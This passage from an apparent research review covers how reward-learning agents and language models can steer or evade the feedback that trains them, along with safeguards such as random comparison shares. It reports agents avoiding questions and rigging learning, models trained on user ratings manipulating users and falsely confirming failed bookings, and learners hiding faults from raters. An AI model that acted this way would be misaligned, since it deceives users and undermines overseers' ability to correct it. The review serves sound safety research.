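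The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. For the comparison, Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct. In the table, the nominal value is the standard agent's score under the goal it ended up with, and the true value is its score under the mother's goal. The counterfactual agent always used the goal the mother would have given.

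| Belief about the parents | Standard agent's behaviour | Nominal value | True value | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
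| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but its learning process counts her answer only if the agent hears it. The agent makes a five-move trip when one move would have been enough.

In the second row, the agent steers by refusing to ask. It could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but as long as it asks neither, the money counts for half of 10 points. The agent goes straight to the money, for a nominal value of 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the goal both parents would have given, the money is worth nothing, so the true value is −0.1.

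In the third row, the agent has no process it can rig, but it still gets a poor result because it saves two moves by asking the father, who is closer. Its true value averages 5.2 when the parents agree, but when they disagree it collects the wrong item and gets −0.3. Each case occurs half the time, so the overall average is 2.45.

The results show that an agent can learn to avoid a question through trial and error, without any instruction to deceive. But the grid is tiny, and the agents could learn the effect of each question from repeated trials, so a language model might not find similar strategies.

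### The counterfactual remedy

The counterfactual agent in these experiments pursued the goal it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, in this case going to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour. That agent can write the reward function itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because what it writes is not evidence of what that person would have written.

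The method works for any learning process. For each possible environment, it calculates which histories the default policy would produce and which reward functions would result from them. The reward function then depends only on the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

For comparisons, the default could be to draw pairs at random from a fixed pool and send them to randomly chosen raters. The agent's target would be the reward model that those raters' answers would have produced. The agent could still choose informative comparisons to estimate that target, but asking leading questions wouldn't change the target.

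This has several drawbacks. The designers have to choose a suitable default, and the mother's answer was right in the gridworld only because the researchers stipulated that it was. The agent also has to estimate what would have happened under the default, which can take a lot of computation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the agent may even ignore a genuine correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. This is a problem for RLHF because fresh comparisons are valuable partly for revealing mistakes that only the latest model makes.

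Armstrong and colleagues also argue that if people can modify a learning process at run time, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But developers usually want to be able to change the questions, the raters and the instructions when they find a problem.

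*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* suggests a compromise in which the agent uses an uninfluenceable process but plans as if people will never replace it. By its own calculation, the agent would then gain nothing from preventing a replacement. The proof assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

The same paper analyses direct learning, in which an agent treats a person's preferences as an unknown fact and uses answers only as evidence. Under its assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the answers is to make them more informative. But the designers have to specify how answers relate to preferences, and the agent can't correct that specification from data because it never observes the preferences. An error such as the unmodelled length effect could therefore persist. An incentive to gather information can also be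 harmful, for example if an agent forcefully interrogates someone to find out what they want.

Even an uninfluenceable learning process protects only the choice of reward function. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent with a fixed reward for making its teacher smile. The process is uninfluenceable because the agent can't change that reward function, but the agent still has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

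### Choosing raters, prompts and when to stop

Choosing between parents is most like choosing between raters. Suppose one group of raters prefers confident answers, another prefers careful ones, and the reward model treats every rating as evidence of a single shared preference. An agent that can get more reward from confident answers gains by sending questions to the first group. If the target is instead an average of the groups' preferences, with weights set in advance, asking one group more often mainly makes the estimate of that group's preferences more precise.

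The choice of prompts can have the same effect when a reward model is too simple. Suppose raters prefer the longer answer 90% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 10% of the time on emergencies, and the reward model has a single parameter for length. If 90% of the comparisons are ordinary, the trained model predicts that the longer answer wins 82% of the time. If 90% are emergencies, it predicts 18%. An agent that can write long answers more easily than short ones would score better after a series of ordinary prompts. Importance weights would remove most of this advantage if the pool of prompts were fixed, but they would help less if the agent also wrote the prompts.

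An agent can also gain by deciding when to stop asking. Salow mentions someone who keeps inquiring until the evidence gives a claim at least 90% support. For a consistent learner that starts at 50%, the chance of ever reaching 90% is at most 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, because a higher chance would raise its average belief above 50%. But if the agent gets a reward for passing the threshold, a 56% chance is much better than never asking, which leaves it at 50% with no reward.

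Other methods of analysis can be more vulnerable. If someone runs a conventional test with a 5% false-positive rate after each of 20 batches of data and stops at the first positive result, they will find a difference between two equally good responses about 25% of the time. Bayesian methods can have problems too. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) argues that they fully handle this kind of stopping only if the prior adequately represents the analyst's beliefs, which default and convenience priors may not do. A reward model's starting weights are closer to a convenience prior than to anyone's considered beliefs.

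*Learning and manipulating learning* shows how stopping can undermine a learning process that looks careful. An agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks a random guard and adopts the answer, it may learn the wrong goal, but it can't steer the process. It can steer if it adopts the truthful guard's answer only after investigating until it is certain which guard that is. If cake is harder to provide, and the agent becomes nearly certain that the truthful guard will say "cake", it can stop investigating and never commit to a goal. Ji and colleagues' label-saving method also involves a stopping decision, since raters no longer see a pair once the model's predicted gap exceeds a threshold.

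A learner can gain by steering the answers only if its reward depends on the effect of its questions. In the DeepMind system, a separate rule picks the pairs, and training does not directly reward the language model for influencing which pairs raters see. The incentive would be stronger in a system that trained one agent to both choose questions and write responses over many rounds, and rewarded it according to the final reward model.

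### What happens when language models train on user feedback

Experiments that test such a system are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns language models that steer people with their responses but do not control which questions people answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

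The conversations covered four situations, and the model learned harmful ways to get good ratings in all of them. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, and agreed with extreme political views. When users asked for advice about trying something harmful for the first time, it left out the risks. When its ticket-booking tool failed, it sometimes told users the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave better ratings when they weren't told about it. Some of these behaviours appeared after only a few rounds of training.

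The model could also learn to treat people differently. In one experiment, only 2% of simulated users rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

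Countermeasures had mixed results. In the conversations about harmful desires, adding safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in bad weather.

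These experiments used simulated users, some of whom behaved unrealistically, so they don't show how often real feedback would have these effects. Williams and colleagues cite concurrent research by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines users steering the model instead. It reports that users who can only rate a model's responses can make it spread false information with a small amount of malicious feedback. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often models use manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change, using experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It doesn't test training on feedback or the selection of comparisons.

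Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users because a model usually has no information about who will judge its response. Its tactics have to work on raters in general. A selection rule that matches comparisons to raters could weaken this protection. For instance, if questions about economics always go to the same few specialists, a language model could learn which arguments those specialists reward, even without access to their names.

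## Can a misaligned learner keep its faults from being asked about?

A misaligned learner could hide its faults without steering raters' answers, by never asking about them. A learner is misaligned if it pursues goals its designers did not intend, or contains a model that does. Such a learner might behave well on nearly every prompt and badly on a few. A comparison on one of those few could reveal the fault, so a selection rule that never picks them would keep it hidden.

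Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 Atari study, has posed this as an open problem. In his scenario, a powerful prediction algorithm imitates a person by answering 100,000 questions a day. The person has time to answer only one of them, and the algorithm learns from that answer. A day is bad if any of the 100,000 predictions is unacceptable. The algorithm is opaque, so its developers can see its predictions but not its hypotheses. They want to choose each day's question to minimize the number of bad days, even if an adversary decides where the errors fall.

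In one of Christiano's examples, the algorithm gives a 50% probability to an accurate model of the person and 50% to a bad model that differs from it only in a few strategically chosen situations. One answer about any of those situations would rule out the bad model, but answers about other situations fit both models equally well.

### The odds of finding a rare fault at random

If the fault affects 1 question in 100,000, the probability that none of 10,000 random questions is affected by it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%. The chance of finding the fault is therefore only 9.5%. If raters notice it only half the time when they see it, the chance falls to 4.9%.

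Finding the fault with 95% probability would take about 300,000 random questions, or more than 800 years at one a day. Random checks work much better for common faults. If the fault affected 1 question in 1,000, then 10,000 random questions would almost certainly reveal it.

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much the algorithm still has to learn. A prediction's loss, measured in bits, is higher the less probability it gave to the actual answer. He assumes that over any series of questions, the algorithm's total loss is at most 10 bits more than that of a good enough predictor. On a bad day, the extra loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit. A random question from that day therefore uses up an average of at least 1/100,000 of a bit of the 10-bit allowance, so there could be 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days before the algorithm has learned enough. Christiano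 wanted a limit that doesn't grow with the number of questions per day. He doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days in the worst case.

### Asking where predictors disagree

The problem is easier if developers can examine the competing hypotheses. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate predictors, one of which is always right, and the person answers consistently. Each day, the developers ask the person a question on which the remaining candidates disagree. Every answer eliminates at least one candidate, so the developers need to ask at most 999 questions, no matter how many the system itself answers per day.

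A bad predictor can't hide an error from this procedure, because the procedure asks the person when the bad predictor's answer differs from the good predictor's. When the two answers match, the bad predictor does no harm on that question.

An opaque algorithm provides no list of candidates to compare. Developers could ask it to find questions it will answer badly, but a bad score may only mean that the person's answer was unpredictable. To distinguish this noise from reducible uncertainty, they need to know how much better a good predictor would have done. Christiano found no standard measure of this difference that works in the worst case.

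Looking for disagreement can also be dangerous, as Jessica Taylor argues in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. A malicious predictor could deliberately disagree with the good one about a strange question, and the system would then put that question to the person. The question itself could do harm, for instance by containing a message designed to manipulate the reader.

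Taylor's system therefore answers questions one at a time as they arrive, rather than making up its own. When the predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly, it asks the person, uses the person's answer and scores each predictor against it. Otherwise, it gives the answer they agree on. A malicious predictor can still wait for a suitable question, but a question that comes up in ordinary use is unlikely to be harmful to ask.

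The person may not be available when the predictors disagree, so Taylor suggests searching in advance for likely questions that would divide them. The search should be weak, without examining the predictors' internal workings or sifting through a huge number of possibilities, because a powerful search could find a question that a predictor had in effect designed.

This is an argument for taking RLHF prompts from real users. Doing so offers less protection when the learner writes the responses, because raters then read the learner's text regardless of who wrote the prompt.

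*Reliable prediction*, on the website Arbital, connects Taylor's approach to a branch of learning theory called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner must either make a prediction close to a good one or abstain, in which case it sees the true answer. With 100 experts, it can predict whenever all those with a good record nearly agree. But it is hard to prove that such a method works for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or simple linear predictors.

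### An imitator that asks when its models differ

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) extends the idea to a large class of models and to people whose choices are partly random. The imitator starts with many models of the person it imitates and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule each time the person acts. At every step, it keeps the most probable models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it leaves the decision to the person.

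Suppose the imitator has to predict which of two responses a rater would choose, and it has kept two models:

| | Response A | Response B | Ask the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second model | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The imitator picks A 40% of the time and B 30% of the time, and queries the rater the remaining 30%. If both models had assigned each response a probability of 0.5, the minimums would have added up to 1 and the imitator would never have queried the rater. Like information gain, this rule responds to disagreement between models but not to noise that they all predict.

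Taking the minimum of the models' probabilities limits the effect of a bad model. Suppose the true model gives a harmful action a probability of 0.001 and a bad model gives it 0.9. The imitator takes that action unaided with probability 0.001 and asks the person 89.9% of the time. The bad model makes the imitator ask more often, but doesn't make it more likely than the person to choose the harmful action on its own.

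This protection works only if the imitator keeps the true model. The imitator keeps a model if its probability is at least α, an adjustable setting, times the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones. If four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α is 0.05, the imitator keeps the first three. It drops the fourth because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1.

### What the guarantee covers

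Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the probability it had at the start. If w is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, this is 99%. They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If A is the number of possible actions, then

expected total of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where the total runs over all future steps. The imitator may never stop asking completely, but the probability of asking has to fall towards zero for the total to stay finite. While the true model is in the set, the imitator's behaviour also approaches the person's, and events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator.

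The test of the imitator used an invented travel agency with three clients. An employee recommends restaurants by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the employee says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the employee. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes.

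In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the employee an average of about 487 times, and none of the clients left. A client needs a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the requests.

The theorem doesn't explain this low number. If all the models start out equally probable, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example, although the total can't exceed the number of steps, 32,768. The limit on unlikely events includes the same enormous constant. Cohen and colleagues describe the dependence on α and w as disappointing and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

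The guarantee also assumes that the true model is one of the candidates, which was true by design in the travel agency. Cohen and colleagues accept that no computer model is likely to match a real person exactly. Developers must also set α well below w without knowing w. The result about unlikely events also requires an action to have the same consequences whether the imitator or the person chose it.

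*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a related rule to several complete language models, some of which may be unsafe. A randomly chosen model generates an output. The system is more likely to accept this output if the lowest probabilities the models assign to it are close to the average across all the models. If the system rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer.

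With the two models in the table, a target of one safe model and a single attempt, this produces the same 40%, 30% and 30% as the imitator, except that the system abstains where the imitator would ask. Allowing three attempts reduces abstention to 0.3³, or 2.7%, but weakens the guarantee. With R attempts, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times that of the safest model, so three attempts could triple it.

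Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, since they can word the same answer differently. Low overlap would make the system abstain often. A rater's choice between two responses has only two outcomes, so overlap should be less of a problem when models predict choices than when they write text.

### How many questions would a person have to answer?

Michael Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presented the imitator as an answer to the risk that training produces a model with goals of its own. Christiano replied with a difficult case in which there are 1,000 equally probable hypotheses about a person, one of which is correct, and 1,000 decisions to make. On one unknown decision, all 999 bad hypotheses lead to the same catastrophic action. On each of the other decisions, only one bad hypothesis is wrong.

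Every decision initially divides the hypotheses 999 to 1. The system can't tell whether the one that disagrees is the correct hypothesis or a bad one, so it has to ask about all 1,000. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, which could be astronomically large for a detailed model of a person.

Cohen agreed that his method could do no better in this case, but thought the case unrealistic. He expected most hypotheses to be wrong about ordinary behaviour, so early answers would eliminate many at once. Harmful models would also tend to misbehave at the same few high-stakes moments, so one answer could expose them all. Christiano objected that a competent harmful model would avoid misbehaving whenever it expected the system to ask.

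Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, proposed a rule that needs fewer questions if developers can put limits on two starting probabilities: at most ε for all the harmful hypotheses together, and at least δ for the correct one. For a question with two possible answers, the system adds up the probability of the remaining hypotheses supporting each answer. If one answer leads by more than ε, harmful hypotheses can't have changed the result, so the system gives that answer. It also answers if all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks a human.

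At first, the system asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the remaining probability. Once that probability has fallen to about ε, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis with a starting probability of δ or more. The system asks roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total. If ε is 1% and δ is 0.01%, that is about 7 + 100 = 107 questions.

Christiano accepted this result for people who answer consistently, but thought ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A trillion-bit description of a person might have harmful alternatives 100 bits shorter, and in the usual theory each bit saved doubles a hypothesis's starting probability. Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler, because a harmful model has to predict the person and also compute when to misbehave. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the ratio.

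In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute the case for extinction risk from very advanced imitators of humans. They reject one of Christiano's arguments and the argument from deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect its own goals. But they consider systems trained to imitate people, whereas RLHF also trains a language model to earn high scores.

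### From explicit models to neural networks

The system can compare Taylor's separate predictors or Cohen's separate models, but training a neural network usually produces a single set of weights. Christiano compares this training to searching for the one most probable hypothesis, and expects efficient systems to run only one hypothesis most of the time. Keeping many alternatives running could make each prediction require far more computation. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger attributes most of the danger to the ways ordinary neural network training differs from ideal Bayesian learning.

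In practice, an ensemble takes the place of a list of hypotheses. It protects against a fault only if at least one member disagrees with the others about it, and members that share most of their training may all agree.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested selection by disagreement using existing human judgements of summaries. They fine-tuned every reward model in their ensemble from the same language model. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one on which the ensemble's predictions varied most, choosing up to 4,096 in total. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on random comparisons.

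To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human data and used it as the rater, so they knew the true probability of each choice. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. The ensemble was therefore often confident where it was wrong. They suspect that its members were too similar because they came from the same language model.

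In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed more about responses chosen to score well, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. When each picked the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time.

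Ensembles also worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In one summarisation test, responses chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models beat the starting model's responses 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

But even separately pretrained models shared some faults. Eisenstein and colleagues found five, including a preference for answers written as lists. About 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, compared with about 50% of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length in one task and left out numbers in another. The ensemble members all rewarded these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the faults.

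### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that this limitation applies to any ensemble. Suppose three reward models each give a flattering response 5 points. The response may be worth 5, or it may be worth 2 and all three models overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the cases without further assumptions. A human answer could help, but because the models agree, a rule that selects comparisons by disagreement gives no reason to request one.

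Adding more members does little if their errors are correlated. The number of independent models that would reduce error by the same amount is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where J is the size of the ensemble and ρ is the average correlation between the members' errors. An ensemble of 100 with a correlation of 0.5 is worth about two independent models. Its members still disagree about half as much as independent ones would, so the ensemble can appear varied while sharing a large error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a language model trained on a growing ensemble converges to the result of training on the members' average score, including any bias they share.

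The hundred small networks in the DeepMind system all use one language model's representation of a response. If that representation leaves out the difference between a sound argument and a persuasive bad one, none of the networks can detect the difference. The networks can also extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, and suggest that epistemic neural networks, the type of method DeepMind used, may do so too.

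### Blind spots and concealment

A shared fault can arise without any strategy. In the earlier example, every reward model learned to prefer longer answers because nobody had compared answers about emergencies. If developers add emergency prompts to the random checks, the reward models will make the same mistake on them, and raters' choices will expose it.

A learner that strategically conceals a fault might answer the added prompts well and misbehave only where it expects no rater to look. The 9.5% figure would then be too optimistic, because it assumes that the fault is as common in checked cases as elsewhere. If the learner recognised 90% of the checks and behaved well on them, 10,000 random questions would be no more likely to find the fault than 1,000 questions it didn't recognise, and the chance of finding it would be about 1%. To conceal the fault this way, the learner would need a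 reason to protect it and the ability to predict which of its outputs people will see.

The risk also depends on which model computes the uncertainty. If a separately trained model does this and selects comparisons from a pool of users' prompts, the language model would have to predict or influence those selections to avoid a question. The separate model may have blind spots, but they won't necessarily coincide with the language model's faults.

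In methods based on DPO, the same network can supply both the answer and the estimate of how uncertain it is. If that estimate is low on the prompts where the network is at fault, the selection rule will skip those prompts, whether the low estimate is deliberate or accidental. A bad predictor in Taylor's system can't avoid selection this way, because the system compares its prediction with the others' and never relies on its own uncertainty estimate. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being confident about particular faults, so deliberate concealment would require a network that already had some aim of its own.

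Many systems fall between these two arrangements. Asghari and colleagues use one network to write responses and another to choose the pairs, but both start from the same Gemma model. Training changes the two networks in different ways, though a fault in the original model could remain in both.

### What experiments have shown

No published experiment appears to show a language model strategically choosing comparisons to hide a fault from raters. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to influence the outcome of their own reinforcement learning through what they explored. The closest evidence about preference data comes from *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), which studies a model that influences comparisons only by writing the responses.

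Researchers deliberately trained a language model so that its better responses tended to contain an irrelevant feature, which was the word "AI" in the main experiment. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the highest- and lowest-ranked responses formed a comparison. Only the highest-ranked response contained the word in 41% of these comparisons, and only the lowest-ranked one did in 0.12%. When people judged the responses, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

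When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs with similar content, it chose the version without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Such comparisons would have helped the reward model separate the word from quality, but the language model's own responses rarely provided them. After the language model was trained on the preferences, the share of its responses containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

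A selection rule would have had trouble correcting this, because it can't pick a matched pair that isn't in the candidate pool, and a rule that favours large gaps would tend to pair a good response containing the word with a bad one lacking it. The same thing happened with more serious biases. Using a reward model to pick the best of up to 16 responses increased the share that promoted a brand, made sexist claims or expressed a wish for self-preservation.

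Picking the best of 16 responses raised the share of biased ones from 11% to 33% even when they were only slightly better than the others. The share didn't rise when biased responses were no better.

Collecting fresh comparisons from the updated model did not help until the fifth round. By then, both responses in most of the new pairs contained the word, so the new data no longer favoured it. Response quality also improved more slowly in that round. Hahm and colleagues built the link between bias and quality into their model, and do not settle whether ordinary training would produce such a link.

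## Which safeguards keep the savings and limit the risks?

Developers can keep much of the benefit of selection while limiting what the selection rule controls. The simplest way is to draw a fixed share of comparisons at random from the candidate pool and let the rule choose the rest.

### A fixed share of random comparisons

Suppose a developer has 100,000 candidate comparisons and can afford 10,000 labels. The developer draws 2,000 comparisons at random, lets the selection rule choose the other 8,000, and records each candidate's overall chance of selection. If all 10,000 were drawn at random, every candidate would have a 10% chance of being labeled. The 2,000 random draws give every candidate at least a 2% chance, however low the rule ranks it. An importance weight relative to uniform sampling can therefore be at most 10%/2% = 5.

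The random labels also show how well the reward model works across the whole pool, provided the model hasn't yet trained on them. If the model agrees with raters on 70% of the 2,000 random comparisons, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/2,000), or about one percentage point.

The loss from choosing some comparisons at random depends on how much more informative a selected label is than a random one. If a selected label is worth three random ones, 8,000 selected labels and 2,000 random ones are worth 8,000 × 3 + 2,000 = 26,000 random labels. Selecting all 10,000 would have been worth 30,000, so the random share reduces the total by about 13%. If a selected label is worth no more than a random one, the random share doesn't reduce the total.

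| Value of a selected label, in random labels | All 10,000 selected | 2,000 at random | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 82,000 | −18% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 26,000 | −13% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 6,000 | +20% |

The loss can't exceed 20%, because the developer gives up only a fifth of the selected labels. Published results fall at both ends of the table. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* reports a large advantage for adaptive selection on about 33,000 Chatbot Arena votes and on MT-Bench, while several rules described earlier did worse than random selection. The calculation is simplified, since the last 2,000 selected labels probably teach the learner less than the first 2,000, which would reduce the loss from the random share.

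Random draws mainly protect against poor coverage, such as the missing emergency prompts in the earlier example. They do little to catch very rare faults, and they can't supply responses that the candidate pool lacks.

### How large should the random share be?

A developer who wants to measure a model may need a larger random share than one who wants to train it. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) estimate an average over a large pool from a small number of selected labels. They first sum a model's predictions for every item. For each item a person has labeled, they then add the label minus the prediction, divided by the probability of requesting that label. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are bad. They report that the method can reduce the number of labels needed by over 80% compared with a classical analysis.

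A poor measure of uncertainty makes this estimate noisier, though not biased. Suppose a reward model is confident about 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and disagrees with raters on 4% of them, while it is uncertain about the other 10,000 and disagrees with raters on 40% of those. The true agreement rate is 92.4%. The estimate starts from full agreement, and each disagreement lowers it. A rule that relies too heavily on the model's confidence might have raters label only 900 of the confident comparisons, so each disagreement found among them would count 100 times.

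| Share drawn at random | Labels on confident comparisons | Labels on uncertain comparisons | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 9,100 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 2,520 | 7,480 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 7,380 | 2,620 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.27 |

In this example, sampling with a 20% random share is still less precise than purely random sampling, and the best random share is about 80%. Similarly, in a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the best mixture for uncertainty sampling had a median random share of 75%.

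Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the data to decide how to mix random sampling with selection by uncertainty. They estimate how large the model's errors are for each kind of item and calculate which mixture would give the most precise result. Because those estimates may be wrong, they then pick the mixture that does best under the worst mistake in the estimates, up to a chosen limit. When they estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate with a poorly trained model, selection by uncertainty alone was less precise than random sampling, and their mixture was more precise than either. The mixture is guaranteed to be no worse than either method only if the sample is large and the estimates of the model's errors are accurate.

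Those estimates can fail where they matter most, because a model's stated uncertainty understates its error on the items where it is confident and wrong (*Counting Under Disagreement*, 2026). If a model gives a 95% probability to an answer that people choose half the time, that probability implies an expected squared error of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45², or about 0.45.

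### A test set that the learner never uses

Testing a model on the labels used to train it makes it look better than it is. A developer can avoid this by reserving some random comparisons for testing and keeping them out of both training and selection.

In the 10,000-label budget, putting all 2,000 random labels in the test set would leave training labels worth 24,000 random ones, 20% less than with full selection, and would remove the cap on the training weights. If the developer split the random labels evenly between testing and training, the training labels would be worth 25,000 random ones, but the standard error of the test would rise to about 1.4 percentage points. The largest training weight would rise to 9, because only 1,000 of the 9,000 training labels would be random.

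A test set can reveal a stretched scale, which rankings and inflated reliability figures can hide. The developer groups the test comparisons by the model's predicted probability and checks how often raters chose the predicted winner. If the model predicted 90% for a group of 200 comparisons and raters chose the predicted winner in only 75% of them, the gap would be about five standard errors.

The test set becomes less useful over time. After several updates, the language model no longer writes responses like those in the test set, so the developer needs new random comparisons. If the developer repeatedly uses the same test set to pick the best-scoring version, that version's score will tend to be too high.

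### How adaptive exams restrict their selection rules

Adaptive exams have used similar restrictions for decades. Content balancing controls how many questions come from each subject, and exposure control limits how often any one question appears.

Leung, Chang and Hau (2003), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated a 28-question mathematics test with 11 questions on numbers, 7 on measurement, 5 on data handling and 5 on geometry. They compared three ways to meet these targets:

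- Take the next question from the subject furthest below its target.
- Draw the next subject at random, with probabilities equal to the target shares, and remove a subject from the draw once it has all its questions.
- Take the most informative question from any subject that hasn't reached its target.

In the first two methods, the rule picks the most informative question within the chosen subject. All three methods gave almost equally accurate scores. The random draw over-exposed the fewest questions, while the first method made the order of subjects easy to predict.

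Exposure control addresses a different problem. If every candidate starts with the same estimated ability, a rule that maximises information gives them all the same first question, and candidates can pass it on. The Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006) explains how the US military's entrance exam prevents this with the Sympson–Hetter method:

1. Set a maximum share of candidates who may see any question, such as one third.
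2. Give each question a number K, the probability of using it when the rule selects it. Start with K = 1 for all of them.
3. Simulate the exam for 1,900 candidates with a realistic range of abilities. When the rule selects a question, use it with probability K. Otherwise, set it aside for that candidate and try the next most informative one.
4. Count the share of candidates for whom the rule selected each question.
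5. If that share exceeds the maximum, set K to the maximum divided by the share. Otherwise, set K to 1.
6. Make sure that enough questions have K = 1 to fill a whole exam.
7. Repeat the simulation with the new values until the highest exposure settles near the maximum.
8. Use the final values in the real exam.

If the rule selects a question for 60% of candidates and the limit is one third, K becomes one third divided by 0.6, or about 0.56. Holding that question back sends some candidates to other questions, which may then exceed the limit, so the simulation has to run several times. In the paragraph comprehension test, the highest exposure fell from 100% in the first simulation to 54% in the second and 41% in the third, before settling at about 36%.

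The bulletin describes the loss of precision as very small for arithmetic reasoning and more noticeable for candidates of average ability in paragraph comprehension. Leung and colleagues measured the effect of tightening the limit from 20% of candidates to 10%. These are their results for the first balancing method:

| Test length | Mean squared error, 20% limit | Mean squared error, 10% limit | Increase |
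|---|---|---|---|
| 16 questions | 0.089 | 0.102 | 15% |
| 28 questions | 0.053 | 0.064 | 21% |
| 40 questions | 0.040 | 0.054 | 35% |

For the 28-question test, the tighter limit cost about as much precision as removing five questions.

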